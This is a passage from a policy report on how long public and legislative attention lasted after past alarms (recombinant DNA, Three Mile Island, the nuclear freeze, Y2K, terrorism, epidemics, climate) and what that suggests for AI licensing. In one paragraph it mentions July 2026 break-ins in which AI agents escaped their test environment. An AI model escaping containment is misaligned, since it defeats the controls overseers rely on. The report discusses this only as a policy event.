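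Fredrickson says the whole dispute lasted half a decade. He later estimated that recombinant DNA had taken at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978, as the bioethicist LeRoy Walters notes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, but it then relaxed them quickly, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters thinks the whole episode delayed the science by two or three years at most.

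Some organizers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the NIH committee in 1980 and 1981, but it survived and later began reviewing gene therapy. Local attention lasted much longer than national attention. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, and the company's president was soon sampling sewer water and answering questions from the city. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had their own rules by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to like them because clear rules made a sudden local ban less likely.

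### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

People had warned about reactor accidents for years before one happened. In February 1976, three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division to campaign against nuclear power. Most Americans started paying attention on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and residents left the area. The danger remained uncertain for days, and *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, has a chapter for each day from Wednesday to Sunday.

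Public opinion of nuclear power changed less than one might expect after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1976, 48 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants and 31 percent opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. After the accident, 42 percent said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had made no difference. Some of the 42 percent had probably been opponents already, so a question repeated over time is better evidence. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, in the magazine Resources, reviewed more than 40 polls and concluded that support had not eroded, but supporters' lead over opponents narrowed on one repeated question, so that conclusion is a little too strong. Some of the narrowing might have happened without the accident, because opposition had been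 growing moderately through the 1970s.

Resources attributes the mild reaction partly to the accident itself, which people could read in two ways. Supporters were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, hardly any in Japan and West Germany, and possibly a decrease in France.

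A year after the Three Mile Island accident, support for nuclear power in American polls stood between 50 and 60 percent. Richard Pollock of the antinuclear group Critical Mass said in The Christian Science Monitor's *What's happened since TMI* that it was "almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred". By 1982 energy as a whole was off the public agenda, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. This suggests that public attention lasted about three years, though that is a rough measure because worry about energy in 1979 was partly about gasoline.

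The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every commercial reactor, so it could respond to the accident without a new law. It stopped issuing operating licenses for less than a year and a half and changed its safety requirements during the pause. It granted the next full-power license in August 1980. Over the next nine years it licensed more than forty other reactors, most of which had received construction permits before the accident. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979.

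Orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so the later shortage of new plants is not good evidence of lasting public fear. Twenty years after the accident, no new plants were under construction and support had fallen ten points since 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. But opposition had stayed at about a third, while the share who said they didn't know had doubled to a quarter. Most of the lost support had turned into uncertainty, which is more like fading attention than growing alarm.

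### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg and three peace groups published a call for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa also drew up a strategy for 1980 to 1984. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the movement planned to win over peace organizations first, then major interest groups, then "Middle America", and finally take the issue into elections.

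The nuclear freeze campaign worked well for two years. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and organizers delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. That autumn many states and cities voted on the freeze. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), by a former activist, says that a third of the American electorate took part, while The Harvard Crimson's *Nuking the Freeze* (1982) says a quarter of voters did. Both figures depend on where the question was on the ballot and include people who voted no. Support in polls ranged from 57 percent to over 70 percent.

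The press did not always give the freeze much coverage. The Harvard Crimson complained that a Boston television station reported election-night results for every state referendum except the freeze, and that CBS interviewed an organizer for about two minutes near the end of its morning program.

Fear of nuclear war peaked in 1982, according to survey data that Powell discusses in a University of Chicago master's thesis. It was already falling in November 1983, when a huge television audience watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. Press attention to the campaign for a nuclear freeze began to build in 1981 and fell rapidly after 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, so it lasted about three years. In 1987 the campaign merged with another peace group.

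From the spring of 1982, a special White House group worked to counter the freeze movement's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which gave people who feared nuclear war something other than the freeze to hope for. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, but it had no effect on weapons programs. In 1984 Reagan defeated a challenger who supported the freeze, which ended the electoral stage of Forsberg's plan.

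Historians and activists still disagree about what the movement achieved. Its defenders point out that Reagan, who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, opened talks on reducing strategic weapons in June 1982, the month of the march. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* says the movement powerfully undercut public support for his buildup. It suggests that the freeze declined partly because it had succeeded, though it calls the reasons "possibly unknowable". According to the textbook account in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Reagan acknowledged that protest in Europe had made him more willing to reconsider deploying missiles there, but claimed to ignore protest at home.

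A president has little reason to admit that demonstrators changed his policy, so his denial is weak evidence. The White House group is better evidence that officials took the movement seriously, but they may have responded only with publicity and left their negotiating position unchanged. The treaty that removed medium-range missiles came in December 1987, long after attention to the freeze had faded and nearly three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. If the movement helped bring about the treaty, it did so by changing what politicians thought voters wanted, and that effect would have had to outlast the marches by several years.

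### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had long known this. According to McCullagh's *The Year We Noticed Y2K* (1998), reports of the danger at the start of 1998 still appeared mostly in trade publications and at congressional hearings "with more seats empty than full". By the end of that year, every major newspaper had put the problem on its front page and the United Nations had held a meeting about it. The Senate set up a special committee in April 1998. In its report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the committee complained that company boards treated the problem as a technical matter that did not deserve executives' attention. By then it had held nine hearings, on subjects from utilities to hospitals.

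Gallup (1999) followed public opinion through the final year.

| Poll | Had heard "a great deal" | Very or somewhat concerned | Expected major problems | Expected major problems in their own lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 56% | 34% | 14% |
| March 1999 | 56% | – | 21% | 9% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 36% | 11% | 7% |
| November 1999 | – | – | 12% | 3% |
| December 1999 | – | – | 7% | 3% |

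Gallup found that the share of people who had heard a great deal rose by 25 points, while the share who were concerned fell by 20. If the share expecting major problems fell steadily between the March and August polls, it halved in about five months. The awareness question cannot show attention fading, because it asked for a running total of how much people had heard before the interview.

The public seems to have calmed down about Y2K because repairs were going well. By August 1999 critical sectors of the economy had made significant progress, and most people Gallup interviewed agreed that things were improving. Officials and companies kept working because, even if they had stopped worrying, they had to finish the repairs by 31 December, a date nobody could postpone. A deadline can therefore hold the attention of the people responsible for a problem after the public has relaxed.

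The Y2K bug caused few serious failures in January 2000, and attention to it ended almost at once. In a YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 57 percent said people had expressed too much concern about it, 25 percent said the right amount and 4 percent said too little. People who call it a false alarm can point to countries that spent far less on repairs and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that testers found and fixed real faults in advance, and that the countries that spent less often relied less on computers and also benefited when suppliers corrected products sold around the world.

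The quiet outcome of Y2K cannot show whether the repairs were necessary, since both sides of that argument would have predicted it. Answering that question requires comparing repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones. Few people who remember a calm New Year's Day will ever see such a comparison, so successful precautions may make the next warning less believable.

### What made the difference

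| | Recombinant DNA | Three Mile Island | Nuclear freeze | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of attention | Half of the NIH director's time | Energy on the public agenda | Press coverage of the movement | Front-page news and hearings |
| Rough duration | 1976–78, within a five-year dispute | 1979–82 | 1981–83 | 1998 to January 2000 |
| Visible accident | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed deadline | No | No | No | Yes |
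| Body able to act without a new law | NIH, and cities through their health powers | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president, who opposed the freeze | Owners of the computers |
| Reassurance from those who first warned | Yes | No | No | Partly, as repairs advanced |
| What remained | Looser rules, a review committee, local laws | New safety requirements | Disputed influence on arms talks | Repaired systems, and doubt about the warning |

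The durations were measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The cases do show that attention can last a long time without an accident, and that an accident may not change opinion much. Recombinant DNA stayed in dispute for years although nobody had fallen ill. Three Mile Island was a textbook focusing event, but a year later one activist thought people had forgotten it.

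The AI break-ins of July 2026 can be interpreted in two ways, as Three Mile Island was. Optimists can point out that Hugging Face contained the intrusion, while pessimists can point out that the agents escaped their test environment at all. If opinion follows the earlier pattern, each side will take the incident as support for what it already believed. However, AI companies could have another incident within weeks, whereas American reactors did not have another partial meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island.

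What remained after each alarm depended most on whether an agency could act without new legislation. The NIH funded most of the early DNA research, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, and it wrote them while Congress was still deciding whether to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop issuing licenses. The freeze campaign needed agreement from the Soviet Union and from a president who opposed it, and its legacy is the least certain of the four.

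The government has less leverage over AI than it had over recombinant DNA research. Frontier developers do not depend on government grants, and in early December 2026 no American agency had power over them comparable to the NIH's power over its grantees. They resemble the private companies that were outside the NIH's reach in 1977. Zimmerman wanted his bill to include fines because the government could not punish those companies by cutting off grants they did not receive. Congress did not pass the bill, and for several years companies such as Genentech submitted their plans to the NIH committee voluntarily. An AI licensing rule would have to succeed where that bill failed, so its supporters probably need congressional attention to last longer than the biologists needed it to.

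Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and the 2023 AI pause letter both asked experts to stop some of their own work while others assessed the danger. Scientists complied with the first, but AI companies ignored the second. Berg's letter covered two kinds of experiment in a small field whose members knew each other and mostly depended on the same funders. The pause letter asked rival companies to give up six months of progress on their main product.

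Those who first warned about AI also seem less likely to offer reassurance later. Curtiss and Watson could change their minds because researchers had tested the danger. Laboratories had grown the same K-12 strain since the 1920s, and researchers had used volunteers to test whether it could settle in the human body. Those results continued to apply, whereas a test that clears one AI model is weak evidence about a more capable one released a few months later. So far, concern has also grown, with Amodei going from signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 to asking companies to slow down by 2026.

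Some people hope that the AI warnings will turn out like those about recombinant DNA, with a few years of caution followed by relief. That would be a good outcome even if the danger proved small. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted his warning, he answered that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". But the relief about recombinant DNA depended on evidence that arrived within about three years. If AI researchers cannot produce similar evidence, the public may lose interest before anyone knows how serious the danger is.

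AI also lacks a deadline. Forecasters disagree by decades about when the most dangerous systems might arrive, and there is no set date when everyone will learn whether the warnings were right. People who warn about AI therefore avoid a moment like January 2000, when the public decided that nothing had happened, but managers and legislators can always put the work off until next year.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

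All four of these alarms are famous partly because they held attention for a long time. Suppose that experts raise 100 alarms about new technologies and that ten hold public attention for more than a year. If historians write about nine of those ten, and about nine of the 90 that faded sooner, half of the alarms in the history books will have lasted more than a year, compared with one in ten of all alarms. A reader who knew only the books would expect a new warning to hold attention for far longer than it probably will.

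Recombinant DNA shows how large the difference in records can be. Fredrickson lists tape recordings of the Asilomar conference, at least four books with detailed accounts of it, and a collection at MIT whose interviewers were questioning participants by March 1976. *A Controversy On Tape* is about that oral history itself. A scare that ended after two weeks of headlines will not have an archive. Researchers interested in AI narrow the selection further by looking for cases that resemble their own. Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of scientists reducing a risk from a new and fast-moving technology, which people worried about AI would like to see happen again.

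The records can also make attention look shorter than it was. Scheffler argues that historians considered the matter settled by the early 1980s because they followed university biologists and the federal debate. Dozens of towns around Boston were only then starting to write their rules. An account of AI that followed only Congress could similarly miss continuing attention in state legislatures and city councils.

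The bias matters less for some AI warnings than for others. Sharma's resignation in February 2026 was one of many alarms that few people noticed, so the four famous cases are a poor guide to it. The wave that began that summer was already large, so comparing it with other large waves is fairer, although even those became famous partly because they lasted.

A better estimate would start from a list of alarms compiled before their outcomes were known. Researchers could list every danger from a new technology that congressional committees held hearings on in, say, 1975, then track each one in newspapers and legislative records for ten years. The list would include recombinant DNA, along with many alarms that few people now remember.

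## Case histories of attacks, epidemics and environmental problems

Pollsters followed most of the technology alarms for only a few years, but they have asked about terrorism and the environment for decades. Governments also keep records of what they spend on epidemics. Terrorism, epidemics and environmental problems had all killed people before attention to them peaked. Frontier AI has not caused the catastrophe people warn about, so attention to the AI warnings could well fade sooner.

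### Terrorism since 2001

In a Gallup poll that ended the day before the attacks of 11 September 2001, less than 0.5 percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, and a month later 46 percent did. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) traces most of the decline that followed, and other Gallup polls cover the rest.

| Poll | Share naming terrorism |
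|---|---|
| October 2001 | 46% |
| November 2001 | 37% |
| September 2002 | 19% |
| April 2003 | Below 10% for the first time |
| 2004, after bombings in Madrid | 19% |
| 2005, after bombings in London | 17% |
| September 2006 | 11% |
| January 2010, after a failed airline bombing | 8% |
| August 2010 | 1% |
| November 2015 | 3% |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 16% |
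| January 2016 | 9% |
| June 2016 | 4% |
| August 2026 | Under 1% |

The share would have halved about every eight and a half months if it had fallen at a constant rate from October 2001 to September 2002, but it fell faster at first. Gallup found that the combined share naming terrorism, national security or war had dropped from 64 percent to just over a third by January 2002, so that broader measure halved in about three months. Web traffic falls much faster, with the first burst of interest in an attack halving in less than two days.

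Gallup suggests that attention declined because Americans increasingly felt their country was winning the war on terrorism, no major attack on American soil followed, and first the war in Iraq and then the economy became the leading problem. Hilgartner and Bosk would stress the competition from Iraq and the economy. But that competition coincided with the absence of major attacks, so this series can't show how long attention would have lasted with only one of them.

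Later spikes in public concern about terrorism may have shrunk more because of the events that caused them than because people were getting used to terrorism. Gallup's *Fewer Americans say terrorism top problem*, from September 2014, observed that each spike since 2001 had been smaller than the one before. These smaller spikes had followed attacks abroad and a bomb that failed to go off. In December 2015, after the attack in San Bernardino, California, *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem* (Riffkin, 2015) reported the highest share of Americans naming terrorism in a decade. That spike lost almost half its height in a month.

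Repeated mass shootings in the United States have not kept public attention on guns either. After two teenagers killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, 10 percent of Americans named guns as the country's main problem, but only 1 percent did eight months later. The share reached 7 percent after the Newtown shooting of 2012 and fell below 1 percent within a year, according to Gallup.

On this measure, attention to terrorism fell almost to its original level. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) gives the August 2026 figure. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) shows that the share was still no more than 1 percent in September, the month of the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Downs expected a problem that had been through his cycle to keep a higher average level of attention, but attention to terrorism now rises only in occasional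 spikes.

Concern about terrorism held up much better than unprompted mentions of it. In August 2010, 1 percent of respondents named terrorism unprompted as the most important problem, but 75 percent called it extremely or very important to their vote. In February 2014, 77 percent called international terrorism a critical threat. A politician who looked only at the most-important-problem question would have wrongly concluded that voters no longer cared.

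### What the attacks left behind

President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Transportation Security Administration on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the agency still runs airport security, according to AFAR's *After the 9/11 Attacks, the TSA Was Created* (2026). He signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security a year later, on 25 November 2002, according to KGTV's *How 9/11 created the Department of Homeland Security* (2026). In a poll two months before that signing, the share of respondents naming terrorism had already fallen to 19 percent. The department combined 22 agencies and now employs more than 260,000 people.

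Counterterrorism spending peaked even later. The Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018) puts the peak at $260 billion in 2008, when fewer than a tenth of Americans named terrorism as the main problem. Spending was still $175 billion in 2017, eleven times its 2001 level. Its share of the spending that Congress sets each year rose from under 2 percent in 2001 to 22 percent in 2008, then fell to just under 15 percent about a decade later. A Defense One article on the same research warns that the underlying data are inaccurate. The total also includes military operations abroad, so it reflects the course of wars as well as the strength of domestic institutions. Even if the figures are off by a large amount, spending would still have been high long after attention had gone.

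The Department of Homeland Security's budget was about $31 billion in its first full year, and the Trump administration has requested $118 billion for 2027, according to The Center Square's *25 years after 9/11* (2026). Prices have risen by roughly three-quarters over that period, so the request is about twice the original budget in real terms. But much of the department's current work has little to do with terrorism. Lawfare's *The Changing Face of the Department of Homeland Security* (2026) says the department has strayed far from its original conception, most recently by concentrating on immigration, and that almost nobody supports it.

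The legal powers have drifted in the same way. Congress authorized military force against al-Qaeda and its associates in 2001. Presidents of both parties have since used that authorization in Syria, Yemen and Somalia, and Trump used it in Nigeria in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How counterterrorism has empowered Donald Trump's imperial presidency* (2026). When a law can stay in force without public attention, governments can also put it to new uses without the public noticing. People who want AI licensing to outlast the current alarm should expect the same of a licensing office, which a later government could use to favor particular companies or punish critics.

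The public may have forgotten about terrorism, or it may have sensibly relaxed. Terrorists have killed 122 people in the United States since the 2001 attacks, far fewer than officials feared, and Hindustan Times partly credits the new agencies. If that is right, most Americans stopped thinking about terrorism while the agencies' large staff kept working on it, which is roughly the arrangement Kuran and Sunstein recommend. As with the Year 2000 repairs, though, a good outcome doesn't prove that the precautions were necessary.

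### Epidemics: panic and neglect

Public health officials complain of a "cycle of panic and neglect". Governments spend freely when an outbreak frightens people, then cut back after it ends, which leaves them unprepared for the next one. In this report's terms, preparedness funding has a high peak and a low floor.

After the 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress set up a program to prepare American hospitals for emergencies. Its budget fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020, a cut of nearly half before adjusting for inflation, so it was near its lowest level when COVID-19 arrived. Fear of one threat can also fund preparation for another. Fear of bioterrorism had already secured funding for the program when SARS infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2003 and killed nearly 800.

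The SARS outbreak was over within months, and research interest in a vaccine declined with it. Scientists in Houston had manufactured a candidate by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people. The longest-lasting response to SARS was a legal change in 2005, when the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the rules that oblige countries to report outbreaks. The revised rules were still in force when COVID-19 began.

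In December 2014, near the height of American alarm about Ebola, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds, some of it to help other countries detect outbreaks. Fourteen months later President Barack Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. Congress took until September 2016 to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime officials moved more than $500 million to Zika, most of it left over from Ebola, so money meant for preparedness went to the next emergency.

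COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and many people expected it to break the cycle of alarm and neglect. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. Congress never funded the plan at close to that scale. In December 2022 it passed reforms that created a permanent White House pandemic office but provided little new money, and in September 2023 it let parts of its main preparedness law expire. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left the hardest part, the exchange of virus samples for vaccines, to later negotiations. The United States was by then withdrawing from the organization. In 2026 less than 0.5% of Americans named disease as the country's main problem.

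"Neglect" slightly overstates the case, since the hospital program did not exist before 2002 and still had $275 million in 2020. But the size of the harm does not easily explain why terrorism led to a larger response. The United States created a new cabinet department within fifteen months of the 2001 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people, but only a small office in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed hundreds of times as many Americans.

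One possible reason is that the country already had disease control agencies, so Congress saw less need for another. Exhaustion may also have mattered, because by 2022 many people were tired of hearing about the virus, and a plan for the next pandemic reminded them of restrictions they had hated. Republicans and Democrats were also divided over masks, school closures and vaccines, whereas they had mostly voted together after the 2001 attacks. If exhaustion was the reason, a worse AI disaster might not lead to better laws, because people who had lived through it might want to move on.

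### Downs's forecast for the environment

Downs offered the environment as a test of his theory, and five decades of results are now available. In 1965 Gallup gave Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three deserved the most government attention. Seventeen percent chose pollution, compared with 53 percent in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* tracked opinion from 1970 to 1977 and found that two kinds of question gave opposite results.

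When pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems in their own words, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, as Downs expected. But concern rose when they asked about pollution directly, even though most people thought the country was making progress against it. Between 1973 and 1976, the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 to 66 percent, and the share for water pollution rose from 40 to 67 percent.

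Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed a wide range of national polls and concluded that support for environmental protection had persisted and had "risen substantially in recent years". A common explanation is that the Reagan administration's attempt to loosen environmental rules in the early 1980s alarmed people who had assumed the government was handling the problem. If so, the institutions from the first wave of concern helped cause the second by giving people something to defend.

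*Surging Environmentalism* (Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh, 1994) analyzed 8,311 survey responses from 1980 to 1990 to separate two causes of the recovery in environmental concern. Greener young people replacing older people who died contributed to the recovery, but rising concern in every generation, including among people who had lived through the decline of the 1970s, contributed more.

Bowman (1996) makes the best case against an optimistic reading in *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*. She objects that most of these questions only ask people to affirm a value, such as clean air, that nearly everyone holds. In 1994, 47 percent called pollution a very serious threat, but 77 percent said this of crime and 60 percent of drunk drivers. In a 1981 survey, nearly half of respondents said they would pay $5 to do something about air pollution, but only 6 percent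 would pay $500. Those answers suggest that many people had reached Downs's third stage, in which they notice the cost.

Her objection applies more to the level of concern than to its trend. If people give up nothing by calling pollution serious, that was also true in 1973, yet the share who did so nearly doubled in three years.

In ten polls between January 1994 and January 1995, CBS News and The New York Times asked about the country's most important problem, and the environment reached 1 percent in only one. A pollster working for the National Wildlife Federation asked voters why the environment had not been among their main issues in the 1994 election. Thirty-five percent said that other issues were more urgent, 23 percent said that the candidates had not discussed it, and only 8 percent thought enough had been done. People often don't know why they stopped thinking about an issue, but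 these answers fit competition between issues better than satisfaction with the results. The 23 percent figure also suggests that voters can stop thinking about an issue when politicians don't discuss it.

Downs was therefore right about salience but, on the evidence to 1990, wrong if he meant that people would stop caring. The evidence also supports his forecast that institutions would survive. The Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, still exists. Peters and Hogwood tested the general claim using 2,071 changes to federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas they could compare, organizational activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They could not make this comparison for the environment because its peak came in the 1970s, the last decade in their data.

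Organizations outside government also helped maintain interest in environmental problems. Robert Rohrschneider, a political scientist quoted in the University of Kansas' *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (2015), says there is an infrastructure "that actually sustains interest in these issues beyond ephemeral public attitudes". He also credits repetition, since a citizen who hears about drought ten times in fifteen or twenty years begins to wonder. Frequent AI incidents could maintain attention in the same way, although frequent shootings did not keep guns near the top of Gallup's list.

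Gallup found in March 2002 that concern about most environmental problems had declined over the past year, and suggested that the economy and terrorism might be consuming the public's attention. Terrorism's effect is hard to prove, because on another Gallup question most of the drop came before the September 11 attacks. The share of respondents who would put the environment ahead of economic growth fell from 70 percent in January 2000 to 57 percent in March 2001, six months before the attacks, and then to 54 percent in March 2002.

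### What moved concern about climate change

Public attention to global warming followed Downs's cycle closely until 1997, according to Krosnick and colleagues, then rose and fell again. Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26 percent in 2004, 41 percent in 2007 and 28 percent in 2010. A change in the science does not explain the fall, because the scientific case did not weaken in 2008.

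In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to find out what makes public concern rise and fall. Pollsters had worded their questions differently and asked them irregularly. To get one continuous measure of concern, the researchers combined 74 surveys using a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with earlier and later uses of the same question. For example, if concern rises from 40 to 44 percent on one question between two quarters (a tenth) and from 60 to 63 percent on another (a twentieth), the method estimates an overall rise of between a twentieth and a tenth. It gives more weight to questions that usually move with the rest. The same method could combine differently worded polls on AI, but only if pollsters repeat their questions.

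The result was a quarterly series from January 2002 to December 2010, or 36 points. Brulle and colleagues compared it with five influences: extreme weather, the scientific information available to the public, media coverage, cues from political leaders, and campaigning by groups on each side. They also took account of economic conditions. In simplified form, a model of this kind is

C(t) = a + r × C(t−1) + b₁W + b₂S + b₃M + b₄L + b₅G + b₆E + error.

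C is concern, and the letters from W to E stand for weather, science, media, leaders, groups and the economy in the same quarter. Each b estimates how much concern changes when one influence changes and the others stay the same. The r term allows for concern carrying over from the previous quarter.

Leaders' cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Concern was higher when Democrats in Congress made statements in favor of action and lower when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely depended on the same political and economic factors. Brulle said in an interview that coverage peaked in 2007 and 2008 and then fell to about its 2002 level, matching the rise and fall in public opinion (Solving for Pattern, *Robert Brulle*, 2013). Brulle and colleagues concluded that weather extremes had no effect on national opinion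 and that scientific information had a minimal effect.

In a 2012 Ohio State University release, Craig Jenkins said that teaching people about the threat does not lead them directly to demand action, and that their views depend a good deal on what they hear from political leaders. He called it a political battle. If the same is true of AI, a few senators who keep raising the subject would do more to sustain concern than another open letter from scientists.

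The result does not prove cause and effect. Politicians read polls, so some Democrats may have spoken about the climate because voters were already worried. Politicians and voters may also have responded to the same events, such as Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming, a United Nations panel's major scientific assessment in 2007, and the Nobel Peace Prize that Gore and the panel shared that year.

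Thirty-six quarters is also a small sample for estimating the effects of so many influences, especially since most of them rose and fell only once. The recession deepened in the same months that Barack Obama won the presidency and Congress took up a climate bill, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of influences that moved together only once.

The finding on science is the easiest to misread, because scientists may matter more than the estimates suggest if politicians repeat what they say. Suppose a scientific report leads ten senators to give speeches, and the speeches raise concern by two points. A model that holds the number of speeches constant will attribute the whole increase to the speeches, even though nobody would have spoken without the report. The finding on weather has a different weakness, which is that a drought can alarm Texans without changing the national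 average.

Legal Planet's *Public focus on climate change slow to develop hard to sustain* (2009) compares Pew surveys from 2006 and 2009. The share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 59 to 35 percent, as one would expect if they followed their leaders. But the share also fell among Democrats, from 91 to 75 percent, while their leaders were pressing for a climate law. The post argues that a recession should make climate a lower priority for people without changing whether they think the planet is warming. It suggests that belief fell because people who had been convinced by steady news coverage forgot the details once the coverage stopped.

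### Attention, institutions and party

| | Terrorism | Epidemics | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the top problem, 2026 | Under 1% in August | Under 0.5% | 1% |
| Called a very big problem, April 2026 | 38% (international terrorism) | – | 39% (climate change) |
| What lasted | A cabinet department, airport security, war and surveillance powers | Reporting rules, a smaller hospital program | An agency and the laws it enforces |

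The second row comes from Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026). Salience fell to almost nothing in all three cases, so the survival of an institution can't have depended on it. Survival seems to depend on what happens if Congress does nothing. The Department of Homeland Security and the Ebola fund both began in alarm, but the department has staff, legal duties and a regular budget, and such an agency normally continues until someone gathers the votes to abolish it. Emergency money like the Ebola fund runs out unless someone gathers the votes to renew it, and by then few people are paying attention.

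For AI, this means attention has to last long enough to pass a law, after which the form of the law matters more than continued attention. A testing office with permanent authority could survive years of public indifference, while a commission that expires after two years would need public alarm to return as its term was ending.

Party division affects concern and institutions differently. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) treated global warming as already intensely partisan, compared it with other environmental problems using Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, and found similar patterns of division on those problems. Division can sustain attention to an issue because politicians who disagree about it keep discussing it. But Brulle and Jenkins warn that partisan conflict may leave lasting divisions in the public, and that education alone is unlikely to create sustained support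 for action.

Laws passed by one party also look more fragile. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with no votes against it, and the act is still in force. Democrats passed the large climate law of 2022 without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its clean energy tax credits. The comparison is imperfect, because a tax credit is easier to remove than a regulator. It should still worry supporters of AI licensing, because concern about extinction from AI has grown among Democrats but not among Republicans.

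Partisan division seems to do less damage once a law has passed. In December 2015, 24 percent of Republicans named terrorism as the main problem, compared with 9 percent of Democrats. In a YouGov poll reported in September 2026, 71 percent of Republicans thought the wars and surveillance that followed the 2001 attacks had been worth the cost, compared with 37 percent of Democrats. Most of the powers granted after the attacks are still in place, because both parties voted for them when alarm was high and neither has since assembled a majority to repeal them.

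## Legislative records and the fate of AI licensing proposals

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security within fifteen months of the 2001 attacks. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators to license AI developers, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. Legislative records can help show whether lawmakers lost interest in the danger or stayed interested but could not pass a law.

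### What legislative counts measure

The broadest counts come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. Mentions rose by about a fifth in the year after Google searches about existential risk fell back.

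These are mentions of AI in general, so they can't show whether legislators were talking about frontier risk. The 2024 total also averages only about 25 mentions per country, so a few busy parliaments could account for much of the rise.

The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), reports other measures but not mentions, so the published series ends well before the break-ins of July 2026.

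| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal AI regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by G20 countries | – | – | – | 11 |

The witness count comes closest to measuring congressional attention over time. It rose sevenfold in 2023. In 2025 it was 22 percent lower than in 2023 but still more than five times its 2022 level. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a two-year Congress, so election campaigns are unlikely to explain the drop. But Stanford HAI has no category for catastrophic risk, so testimony about extinction would probably fall under general AI governance, the largest category, along with testimony on many other subjects.

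Hearing counts also depend on the majority party, which controls the committees. In a letter dated 10 August 2026, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. If a committee chair turns down such a request, the hearing count does not reflect it.

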